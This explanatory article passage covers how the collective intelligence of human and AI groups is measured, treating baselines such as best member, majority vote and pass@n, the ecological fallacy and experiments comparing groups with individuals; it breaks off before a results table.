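# Collective intelligence in human and artificial groups: how group achievement is measured and when it is mistaken for individual ability

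## What is the difference between individual and collective intelligence?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to achieve goals by acting together. The group may consist of people, AI agents (programs that act on their own toward a goal, today mostly built on language models) or both. Psychologists, economists, management scholars and computer scientists study it, and much of their work examines how far a group's ability follows from that of its members. The link is often weaker than one would expect, so a judgement that is right about a group can be wrong about its members, and vice versa.

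Wikipedia is an example of a group doing what no member could do alone. Volunteers around the world have written a very large encyclopedia with almost no central control. No single editor has the knowledge or time to write it.

A group can also do worse than individuals working alone, as happened on MoltBook, a social media platform for AI agents. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted their own agents among the more than two million on the platform and had them post tasks. On very hard exam questions, the discussions produced correct answers far less often than leading models working alone. The agents often failed even to count upward in turn, one number per comment, which any one of them could presumably have done by itself. Most posts got no reply.

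### A definition that fits a person, a team or a machine

Comparing individual and collective intelligence requires a definition of "intelligence" that does not assume a brain. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions since the early twentieth century had in common. In nearly all of them, an individual succeeds or fails at some goal in an external environment that it cannot fully know in advance, so it has to cope with a range of situations. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them.

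Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory. Their definition doesn't specify which capacities produce it, since some agents might succeed by means that humans lack. The definition therefore also works for groups. A firm takes in orders and market news, sets prices and ships goods, and we can judge how well it does this in good years and bad without knowing what anyone in it is thinking.

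Legg and Hutter wrote about individuals, and others extended their definition to groups. Gupta (2022), in *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence*, applies almost the same wording to teams, organizations and communities. Malone and Bernstein, in *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, allow people, computational agents and whole organizations as members of a collective, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) proposed tests for groups made up only of AI agents. Researchers don't fully agree on the definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks it among those closest to consensus, whereas Malone, who founded MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, said in a *strategy+business* interview, *Thomas Malone on Building Smarter Teams*, that no single definition would satisfy most experts. This disagreement matters little when comparing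 groups with their members, as long as both are judged by the same standard.

The "wide range" in the definition matters as much as the goals. A program that only plays chess has specialized intelligence, which Malone (2020) defines as success at specific goals in a given environment. A team can be specialized in the same way. Anita Williams Woolley, writing for the OECD, similarly distinguishes team performance research, on what helps a team do one particular task well, from collective intelligence research, on what lets a group handle varied tasks over time.

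Individual ability, then, is how well one person or one AI agent achieves goals across tasks when working alone with stated resources. Collective intelligence is how well a group achieves goals across tasks, given its members, its tools and the way they work together. Some authors use the second term more narrowly. Li and colleagues define it by an inequality, which in slightly adapted notation is:

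G(f₁, …, fₙ; I) > max(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone on task x, I is the structure of interaction, and G is what the group produces. On this reading, a group has collective intelligence only if it beats its best member, and Li and colleagues add that it must do so without a protocol set in advance. But then a committee that does worse than its chair would have no collective intelligence to measure. It is cleaner to treat collective intelligence as a quantity that can be high or low, and to ask separately whether the group beats its best member.

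### What to settle before scoring a group

A group may lack the obvious boundary that a person has and the goals that a person can usually be asked about, so whoever scores it must first decide what counts as part of the group and which goals to score it against.

Judging a group's intelligence requires deciding who belongs to the group. Malone told strategy+business that the observer has to choose, and the group could be a work team, its department, the whole company or the American public. One could even score a single person as a group of neurons. He requires only that separate individuals act together with some interdependence. The choice changes the result. For example, a surgical team's record looks different if the laboratory that ran the blood tests counts as part of the team.

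The observer also chooses the goal, which may be one that no member of the group holds. Malone's example is a crowd on a New York sidewalk. An observer might score it on how evenly people spread out, while each pedestrian only wants to get somewhere without a collision. Economists similarly judge a market by how efficiently it allocates resources, although the buyers and sellers mostly pursue their own interests. If the observer picks the wrong goal, the score won't measure intelligence. For example, someone who fills in the dots of a multiple-choice IQ test to make a pretty pattern will get a low mark however intelligent they are.

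MoltBook's low scores partly reflect a lack of effort, since nobody had asked its agents to care about the tasks. Li and colleagues found that when agents did engage with a question whose answer was scattered over several comments, they could often put the pieces together. The scores are sound evidence of what the platform achieves now, but they only weakly indicate what the same agents would achieve if they were trying.

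Time and tools also need to be held constant. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with unlimited time might solve a hard problem just by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which would not take much intelligence. A group has a version of this advantage, since ten people working for an hour put in ten hours of labour. A person with a search engine draws on pages that millions of other people wrote, and so is working alone only in a loose sense.

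The rest depends on how the members interact. The same five people may work well together around a table but badly by email. At the extreme, as Li and colleagues note, a society of n agents that never read each other's output is equivalent to n independent agents, however capable each one is.

### Correlation, factor analysis and the g factor

Scoring someone "across tasks" raises the question of whether scores on different tasks are related. Psychologists developed statistical methods to answer this for individuals, and researchers later applied them to groups.

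A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how two measurements vary together across a set of people or groups. It does not describe any single person or group. The correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic scores is positive if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on the other. A correlation near zero means there is little or no straight-line relation, and a correlation of 0.3 is a mild tendency with many exceptions.

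In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who score well on one kind of mental test usually score well on other kinds too. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, stress that this need not have been so. The correlations could have been near zero if each task drew on separate skills, or negative if practice at one task reduced skill at others. Test results show that mathematical and verbal talent tend to go together, although many people believe that they trade off.

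Factor analysis summarises the pattern of correlations between test scores. If a thousand people take ten tests, there are 45 pairs of tests and so 45 correlations, too many to take in at a glance. In its simplest form, factor analysis finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that captures the most variation among the people. This sum is the first factor, and a test's correlation with that factor is called its "loading". The second factor captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

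If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variation. That is 37% for ten tests that correlate at 0.3, and 10% for ten unrelated tests, which is no more than each test contributes by itself. In real data on individuals, according to Woolley and colleagues, the first factor generally accounts for 30 to 50%, and the later ones for much less. Psychologists call this first factor g, for general intelligence. A test lasting an hour or less can estimate it, and it predicts school grades, success in many occupations and life expectancy.

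The percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they are related. Five tests that correlate at the same 0.3 give 44%, compared with the 37% that ten gave. Finding a factor also doesn't establish what causes it. Legg and Hutter note that g is compatible with intelligence having many parts, and that a popular view places g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

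IQ scores, which come from tests of this kind, are also relative. They place a person among other people, with the average set at 100. Legg and Hutter reject such a scale for machines because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because the population changes whenever the technology does. The c factor, the proposed counterpart of g for groups, also comes from comparing many groups.

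### Errors from group to member and from member to group

Aristotle discussed two ways of confusing a whole with its parts, which logicians call the fallacies of division and composition. The fallacy of division is to infer that what is true of a whole is true of its parts, such as concluding that a Wikipedia editor must know organic chemistry because Wikipedia covers it. The fallacy of composition is to infer that what is true of the parts is true of the whole, such as concluding that MoltBook can count because every agent on it can. Such conclusions are sometimes true. If every singer in a choir is in Lisbon, so is the choir. But the inference needs a further premise about how the parts combine, and for abilities that premise is usually hard to establish.

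A group's average score can be mistaken for the ability of its typical member. Suppose four in five members of one team score 40 on a test and the rest score 95, while half of a second team score 45 and half score 55. The first team has the higher mean, 51 against 50, but a randomly chosen member of it has an 80% chance of scoring below a randomly chosen member of the second.

Correlations can mislead even more, because their sign can differ between individuals and groups. The standard demonstration is in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), by the sociologist W. S. Robinson. An "ecological" correlation is one between properties of groups, such as the percentages for a state. Robinson used the 1930 US census, which covered 97 million people aged ten and over, to measure the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy. Among individuals it was weakly positive,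 at +0.118. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. But the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born and the percentage of illiterates was −0.526 across the 48 states, and −0.619 across nine larger divisions of the country. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

The reason is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. Two invented states are enough to reproduce the effect:

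| Illiterate residents | Foreign-born | Native-born | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30 of 300 (10%) | 7 of 700 (1%) | 37 of 1,000 (3.7%) |
| State B | 5 of 50 (10%) | 57 of 950 (6%) | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) |

In both states, immigrants are more often illiterate than natives. But state A, which has six times as many immigrants, has the lower overall illiteracy rate.

Robinson also gave the general relation between the two levels. Rearranged, it is:

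r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

Here r is the correlation among individuals, r_e is the ecological correlation, and r_w is the average correlation among individuals within each area. The two η terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly each trait clusters by area. When the traits cluster weakly, η_X η_Y is small and even a large ecological correlation contributes little to r, so the same population can have an ecological correlation of −0.526 and an individual correlation of +0.118.

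A correlation across groups can have the same sign as the correlation among individuals but a different size. Robinson found that the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions, which is more than four times the individual correlation.

Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the −0.526 should have been about −0.46. The correction does not affect his argument. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, relays a reminder that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had published the same warning before Robinson, in 1939. The term "ecological fallacy" dates from 1958.

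Warnings against drawing conclusions about individuals from group data can be taken too far, because group data are the right data for questions about groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes how decades of these warnings left many epidemiologists believing that associations among individuals are intrinsically more truthful than associations among groups.

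Robinson's group figures were at least calculated from individual ones, since a state's illiteracy rate is the number of its illiterate residents divided by its population. A team's solution to a problem is less directly tied to individual results, because it depends on who spoke, who listened and which proposal won. It is not an average of the members' solutions, and their separate scores don't measure these interactions.

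People can overestimate or underestimate ability both when they judge a person by a group's results and when they judge a group by its members, which makes four possible errors. They overestimate a person when they credit them with what a group did, as when a company hires an engineer because of a product that sixty others also built. They underestimate a person when they hold a group's failure against them; someone who had seen only MoltBook's counting threads might decide that its agents cannot count. They overestimate a group when they assume that strong members will make a strong team, and underestimate one when they expect a crowd of unpaid amateurs to write a bad encyclopedia. Errors about individuals often come in pairs, because undeserved credit for one member usually comes at another's expense. Detecting any of the four errors requires measuring the members working alone and the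 group working together, on the same tasks.

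## What should a group's result be compared with?

Suppose five people work separately through a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each gets 60% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then discuss a second list of the same difficulty and get 75% right as a group. The group did better than any member did alone, and better than the 68% that a majority vote without discussion would have produced. But on 99% of the questions at least one of the five would have had the right answer, and the group fell far short of that. The claim that "the group was smarter" is therefore unclear unless we know which of these results the group is being compared with.

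Some comparisons are too easy to be informative. In *Group Performance and Leadership*, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) imagine that individuals pull 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups pull more, but the obvious question is why four people pulled barely more than one.

All the standards below start from what the members achieve alone, but combine those results differently. Several use a nominal group, in which the same number of people work separately and a researcher then combines their answers by a rule.

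### The average member and the best member

A group's result can be compared with its average member's score, which is the expected score of someone picked at random from the group, or with its best member's score, which the group could get by letting its most able person do everything. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* (2022) uses the term "weak synergy" for a team that does better than its average member and "strong synergy" for one that does better than its best. Some studies also count matching the best member as strong synergy, including *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study of teams of language models.

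If five people are each right 60% of the time, the average member and the best member both score 60%. If instead one member is right 90% of the time, another 60% and the other three 50%, the average is still 60% but the best member scores 90%. A group score of 75% then beats the average member but not the best one, which is weak synergy without strong synergy. The group would have scored higher if its best member had answered every question.

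A short test tends to overstate the best member's ability, because the top score is partly luck. If five people who are each right 60% of the time take a 20-question test, the highest of their scores will average about 14.5, or 73%. A group that is right 70% of the time would score below its top member about half the time on a test of the same length, even though no member is better than 60%. Researchers can avoid this by identifying the best member on one set of questions and scoring that person on another.

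Total scores can also hide where a group's advantage comes from. Suppose Ann can answer questions 1 to 6 of a ten-question test and Ben can answer questions 5 to 10. Each scores 6 alone. If each accepts the other's answers to the questions they can't answer, they score 10 together. They beat their best member's score by four points, even though Ann or Ben could already answer each question alone. According to the Wikipedia article *Assembly bonus effect*, Tindale and Larson raised a similar objection in 1992 to a study in which 215 of 222 groups had beaten their best member's total. They argued for comparing results question by question.

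### Majority vote

A vote combines the members' answers without any discussion. Suppose each of five voters independently has a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are. The chance that three particular people are right and the other two wrong is 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.03456. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance that exactly three are right is 0.3456. The chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.2592, and the chance that all five are right is 0.6⁵ = 0.0778. Added together, these give the majority about a 68% chance of being right.

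In general, for an odd number n of independent voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

V(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each of the five people is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 32%, so the vote is right less often than a single voter.

Condorcet published the general result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its conditions in modern terms. The question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the majority decides. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases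 with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority's chance of being right is about 85% with 25 voters and 98% with 101.

To see why it increases, add two voters to a group of n = 2m + 1. They can change the outcome only if the vote was as close as possible. If m people were right and m + 1 wrong, two new right votes rescue the decision. If m + 1 were right and m wrong, two new wrong votes spoil it. Subtracting the chance of spoiling from the chance of rescue gives

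V(n + 2) − V(n) = C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ (2p − 1).

The change is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. Going from three voters to five at p = 0.6 adds 3 × 0.24² × 0.2 = 0.035, which raises the majority's chance of being right from 64.8% to 68.3%.

The restriction to two answers matters because, when a question has many possible answers, the most popular one can win without a majority. Suppose five people are each right 40% of the time and their wrong answers never coincide. Two correct answers are then enough to win, so the most popular answer is right at least 66% of the time, compared with 32% if a strict majority is required.

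### The at-least-one score

The at-least-one score is the share of problems that at least one member solves working alone. Lorge and Solomon (1955) used it in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* to re-examine a much-cited experiment that M. E. Shaw published in 1932. Shaw gave students transport puzzles, including one about getting three jealous husbands and their wives across a river in a boat that holds three. Of the 21 individuals, 3 solved this puzzle (14%), compared with 3 of the 5 groups of four (60%). Shaw attributed the difference to interaction between members.

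Lorge and Solomon pointed out that a group of four has four chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle unaided. If each person succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n people all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

T(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 3/21 and n = 4, this is 46%. Lorge and Solomon calculated that chance alone would produce a gap larger than the one between 46% and 60% more than a third of the time. Shaw's result on this puzzle can therefore be explained without any benefit from interaction, although five groups are too few to rule out a sizeable one.

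On another of the puzzles, none of the 21 individuals succeeded, but three of the five groups did. The formula then predicts that no group will succeed, so Lorge and Solomon rejected it for that puzzle. That rejection depends heavily on there being no individual successes, since just one would have raised the predicted group success rate to 18%.

For the five people who are each right 60% of the time, the at-least-one score is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If each is right 40% of the time, the score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, but the majority vote's accuracy falls to 32%. The table also includes the group with one strong member. All figures assume independent errors.

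| Standard | Five members at 60% | Five members at 40% | Members at 90%, 60%, 50%, 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Best member | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| Majority vote | 68% | 32% | 69% |
| At-least-one score | 99% | 92% | 99.5% |

When the members are n runs of an AI model, researchers call the at-least-one score pass@n. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, prove that no rule that picks one of the separate answers can score higher than pass@n, because the rule can't pick a right answer if no member gave one. This limit applies both to a majority vote and to a judge who reads every member's reasoning and stated confidence.

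The bound holds even if the members tend to make the same mistakes, as long as the at-least-one score comes from counting the questions that somebody got right, because only the formula requires the members' errors to be independent. A group that reliably scores above the bound, with no more time or computation than its separate members had, must be finding right answers that none of them found alone.

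A score below the bound is harder to interpret. If five people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one of them is right 97% of the time, but the group can't tell which one. The at-least-one score is a fair target only if the group can recognise a right answer when a member proposes it, which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck call a eureka effect. River-crossing puzzles have this effect because anyone can check a proposed sequence of moves. A question about the date of an obscure battle lacks it, so a member who knows the date may be unable to convince the others.

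The same group result can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Pappu and colleagues had teams of four language models discuss 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and then vote. The teams scored 28%, while a simple majority vote scored 14%, the best single model scored 29%, and the at-least-one score was 47.5%. The teams therefore did twice as well as the simple vote and about as well as the best model, but 41% worse than the at-least-one score. The abstract reports the 41% as a performance loss relative to the "expert", which for this test means whichever model did best on each question. A reader could easily think that one particular model beat the teams by 41%.

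### The average of several estimates

Many tasks call for a number, and a group can answer them by averaging its members' guesses. The average may not match any member's guess, so the bound on picking doesn't apply to it. If three people guess 80, 100 and 132 when the true value is 100, their guesses miss by 20, 0 and 32, and their mean, 104, misses by 4.

The size of this improvement follows from an identity. Write xᵢ for the guesses, c for their mean and θ for the true value. Each person's error splits into two parts:

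xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Square both sides and average over the n people. The cross term is 2(c − θ) times the average of (xᵢ − c), and it vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − c)².

The squared error of the crowd's mean equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. In the example, the average squared error is 474.7 and the variance is 458.7, so the squared error of the crowd's mean is 16, or 4².

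The variance of the guesses can't be negative, so the squared error of the mean guess is never larger than the members' average squared error. Unless all the guesses are identical, averaging them always produces weak synergy (measured in squared error), even if the members know nothing about the subject, so weak synergy is not evidence of good teamwork. Strong synergy is not guaranteed, and in the example the person who guessed 100 was more accurate than the crowd.

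The identity also does not imply that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate. If the third person guesses 192 instead of 132, the variance becomes about five times as large, but the mean moves to 124 and its error grows from 4 to 24. The worse guess raises the average individual squared error by more than it raises the variance.

The best-known data on averaging come from the English statistician Francis Galton. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the most accurate won prizes. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analyses the 787 usable cards. Galton preferred the median, the guess in the middle of the ranked list, because a majority of voters would consider any other guess too high or too low. He complained that the mean gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Karl Pearson quotes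 this remark in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his biography of Galton.

Galton reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and gave the ox's true weight as 1,198 lb. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) used Galton's working papers to correct these figures to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb, so the median was 11 lb, or about 1%, too high. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight.

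Because the mean had no error, the identity implies that the average squared error of the individual guesses equals their variance. Pearson calculated a standard deviation of 61.9 lb, so a typical guess missed by about 62 lb, or 5% of the weight. But the crowd did not beat its best member, because one competitor also guessed 1,197 lb. Nobody could have identified that person in advance, and among 787 guesses an exact one may well be luck.

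Galton presented the result as a credit to democratic judgment. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that many of the competitors were practised judges of cattle, who knew far more about their task than most voters know about theirs. Galton replied that about 800 people were too many to be mostly experts. The identity holds for experts and novices alike, so it can't settle this dispute. It also doesn't predict that the error would be zero. That required the overestimates and underestimates to cancel, and guesses about a single ox can't show how often they do.

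### When members make the same mistakes

Averaging and voting work best when people err in different directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot doesn't ensure this. People who never speak to one another may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Such common causes tend to make them right or wrong together.

For averages, the cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose that each person's error is zero on average over many tasks and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of nσ² from the individuals and n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of the mean:

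σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If ρ is zero, this is σ²/n, which shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. If ρ is positive, it shrinks only toward ρσ². With a correlation of 0.25, the limit is σ²/4, the same as for four independent people. Five people with that correlation are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.9. Averaging does not reduce a bias that everybody shares, such as a tendency to underestimate heavy animals.

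The accuracy of voting also has a limit. Suppose the five people's 60% accuracy is an average over two kinds of question. They are right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. If their errors are independent within each kind, a majority vote of the five is right 67% of the time. Adding more such voters raises accuracy only toward 75%, because a very large group is right on nearly every ordinary question and wrong on nearly every misleading one. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 60% average would give a limit of 100%.

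The at-least-one score for the same five people falls from 99% to 96%, because the formula applies to each kind of question separately. In the extreme case where everyone knows only the same 60% of the answers, the score is 60% for a group of any size. He and colleagues note that copies of one language model make correlated errors, so adding more of them to a majority vote soon stops helping.

The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two main conditions. Independence is plausible only once we fix all the circumstances that the voters share. But in some of those circumstances, such as when a convincing witness lies, most voters will be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a theorem with weaker premises and a more modest conclusion, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

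### Task types, potential and process loss

The appropriate standard depends on how the task combines the members' contributions. The psychologist Ivan Steiner built a theory of group performance on this point. *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (Steiner, 1966) starts from the observation that a group's accomplishment depends on its task as well as on its members' resources, motivation and coordination. In a 1972 book, Steiner distinguished several types of task, three of which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe in detail.

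In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, the group has to settle on one proposal, so it can do as well as its best member on that problem. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing past an overhang while roped together, everyone has to succeed, so the group does only as well as its weakest member. In a fourth type, which the University of Oregon lecture notes *Task performance* call compensatory, the group's result is the average of its members' estimates.

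How well a group does, and whether adding members helps, depends on how the task combines their results. If five people each work on ten separate problems, with a 60% chance of solving each one, they can expect to solve 30 in total. If all five attempt the same problem independently and only one needs to succeed, the group has a 99% chance. If all five must succeed, the chance is 0.6⁵, or 8%. A sixth person of the same ability would raise the expected total to 36 and the 99% chance to 99.6%, but would lower the 8% chance to 5%.

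Steiner summarised his theory in an equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is the most that a group could achieve with its members' resources. Process loss is the shortfall when members coordinate badly or don't try hard enough, for example when they pull on a rope at different moments or leave the pulling to others. In 1975, Hackman and Morris added a term for process gains, to allow for groups that do better than predicted from their members' separate results.

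Nobody observes potential directly, so researchers calculate it from individual results and an assumption about how those results could combine. The group of five that scored 75% has a process loss of 24 points if its potential is the at-least-one score of 99%, but a process gain of 7 points if its potential is the majority-vote score of 68%. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck assume the best possible combination, so in their account coordination can only cause losses. They acknowledge a debate about whether this assumption overestimates what groups could achieve. It can for yes-or-no questions, as the five coin-tossers show.

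The right assumption also depends on whether members can divide the work. If the strongest climbers go ahead and fix ropes for the others, the party is no longer limited to what its weakest member could do alone.

Lorge and Solomon showed how much sharing partial solutions can help a group with a two-stage puzzle. Suppose that 15% of people can solve both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. A group of four has a 48% chance of including someone who can solve the whole puzzle. If members can pass on partial solutions, each stage needs only one member who can solve it. The probability that nobody can solve the first stage is 0.7⁴, and it is the same for the second. The probability that nobody can solve either stage is 0.55⁴. The group's chance of success is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.7⁴ + 0.55⁴, or 61%. This is close to the 60% of Shaw's groups that got the husbands and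 wives across the river. However, Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to fit that result, so the match is not evidence that the groups worked this way.

Potential also depends on how much time the members had when they worked alone. If five people talk for an hour, their potential is higher if each of them had an hour alone than if they each had twelve minutes, an equal share of the hour. For AI agents, He and colleagues compare a group with as many separate runs as can be made with the same total amount of generated text.

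## Do people working together outperform the best of them?

In experiments, groups of people usually do better than their average member, but only sometimes better than their best one. The outcome depends heavily on the task, and also on what counts as doing well and whether the researchers choose the best member before or after seeing the results.

### One task at five levels of complexity

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups do better or worse compared with individuals as a task becomes more complex. They had participants assign students to dormitory rooms because this task can be made harder without turning it into a different one. Each room is worth a different number of points for each student, and participants try to get the highest total while respecting constraints, such as placing two students in neighbouring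 rooms. An easy version has six students, four rooms and two constraints, and a hard one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. The researchers ranked the versions by how long a computer program needs to find the best assignment.

In the first phase, 1,200 people each did five of these tasks alone. The first 828 who came back and passed attention checks entered the second phase. The researchers sorted them into blocks by skill and by their score on a test of social perceptiveness, then randomly assigned people within each block to work alone (237 people) or in groups of three (197 groups). Group members could talk by text chat and move different students at the same time. Everyone then did five new tasks, ranging from very low to very high complexity, with up to ten minutes for each.

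The study measured quality (the score as a percentage of the maximum), speed (the time taken to submit a solution) and efficiency (quality divided by time). The researchers formed nominal groups by drawing three solo workers from the same block. They compared the real groups with a random member of a nominal group, and with the member who had the best record from the first phase. The second comparison resembles the choice a manager faces when they know the staff's past results. Because the ranking came from earlier tasks, a lucky score in the second phase couldn't make someone the "best member".

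On quality, the groups beat a random individual by about an eighth of a standard deviation but scored about 0.08 standard deviations lower than the individual with the highest earlier scores. The second difference was barely significant (p = 0.047, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

The groups were no faster than individuals on simple tasks. On more complex tasks, they finished sooner than both a random individual and the highest scorer, and on the most complex task they were as fast as the fastest individual.

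The groups were much less efficient than the best individuals on simple tasks, but on the most complex task they were more efficient than even the most efficient individual. Efficiency was the only measure on which they showed strong synergy.

### Why the groups gained time but not quality

The groups could be the most efficient without being the fastest or scoring the highest because no type of individual was both fast and accurate. On the most complex task, the fastest individuals matched the groups' speed but got lower scores, while the highest-scoring individuals did slightly better than the groups but took longer.

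Efficiency on this task also depends mostly on time. Participants averaged about 95% in two minutes on the simplest task, or roughly 48 points per minute, and 85% in six minutes on the most complex one, or roughly 14 points per minute. The lower score accounts for only a small part of the drop in efficiency.

The software recorded the time of every move, so Almaatouq and colleagues could see where the groups gained and lost time. At every level of complexity, groups produced a first solution sooner than individuals did. But they also spent longer trying alternatives after finding their best solution, and longer agreeing to submit. These two delays were about the same on simple and complex tasks, whereas groups took longer than the fastest individuals to reach the best solution on the simplest task and less time on the most complex one.

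Working together therefore had a roughly fixed drawback and a benefit that grew with complexity. The benefit was smaller than the drawback on a two-minute task and larger on a six-minute task. The experiment can't show where the benefit came from. The members may have divided the work, planned their next moves while someone else was active, or settled sooner for a solution that was good enough.

Groups tried more assignments than individuals, at a faster rate and over a wider range, yet the best assignment they found was no better than the one the highest-scoring individuals found. Groups also submitted something other than their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that skilled individuals may be better at judging a move in their heads and so need fewer trials. They also propose giving the group a leader who can decide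 when to stop, and software that saves the best solution so far.

The efficiency measure is based on elapsed time, so a group of three that finishes as fast as the fastest individual has used three times as much working time. The extra labour may be worthwhile when a disaster relief plan is urgent, but a firm with no deadline would do better to give the task to one good person.

Almaatouq and colleagues argue that groups may have a poor reputation in the research literature because laboratory tasks are usually very simple. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern when 85 people did the room task, with groups working over video calls. On a simple version, groups averaged 100% of the maximum and individuals averaged 94%. On a more complex version, groups averaged 90% and individuals 94%, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.052).

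This is weak evidence against the earlier result. The study had only seven groups at each level of complexity, and the statistical test treated their 21 members as 21 separate results. The complex version had just eight students, six rooms and eight constraints. Nederhand and colleagues compared the groups only with average individuals and didn't measure time, where the earlier groups had gained most.

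### Twenty tasks instead of one

An experiment on room assignment, however well designed, can't show how groups perform on other tasks. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) therefore compared groups and individuals on 20 tasks chosen from a "map" of 102.

To build the map, the researchers collected 102 tasks from published studies and 24 features from five older schemes for classifying tasks. Online workers who had passed a qualifying test rated every task on 23 of the features, such as whether it has an objectively correct solution, whether it is useful to split it into parts, and what fraction of the effort is creative thinking. Most questions called for a yes (1) or a no (0), and a few for a number in between. A task's score on each of these features is the average of about 23 ratings. The researchers themselves coded the last feature, whether group members pursue different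 goals. The 24 scores, each between 0 and 1, are the task's coordinates on the map, so the distance between two tasks shows how different they are.

Hu and colleagues wrote low-, medium- and high-complexity versions of the 20 tasks. They randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone (193 people), in groups of three (134 groups) or in groups of six (106 groups). As in the room experiment, they drew nominal groups from the people who worked alone, but here the best member was whoever scored highest on the task itself. That score is harder to beat than the score of the member with the best record on earlier tasks.

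The 120 group conditions covered 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity and with two group sizes. Groups beat a random member of the nominal group in 93% of conditions but beat the best member in only 26%, and these were concentrated in five tasks. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

The advantage of working in a group varied across these tasks, so a researcher who studied only one could have reached a different conclusion depending on which they chose. In Word Construction, where players form words from given letters, groups beat the best individual. In Room Assignment, they beat a random individual but not the best one. In Whac-a-Mole, where players hit targets as they pop up, groups had no advantage over either.

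Hu and colleagues confirmed the 2021 finding that groups' advantage over a random individual grows with complexity in Room Assignment, but in Whac-a-Mole the advantage shrank as complexity increased. The finding therefore does not hold for every task.

### Predicting the result on a new task

The differences between tasks were partly predictable. Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 15 tasks, using the 24 features together with group size and complexity. They then used it to predict the results on the remaining five tasks.

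For comparison, they made predictions from a well-known scheme by the psychologist Joseph McGrath, which sorts tasks into types such as planning, generating ideas and finding a correct answer. One version used these types as fixed categories, and another used the 0-to-1 ratings for the features that come from the scheme. The simplest method predicted the average result for every task. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical prediction error, for the ratio of the group's score to the individual's, where 1 is a tie.

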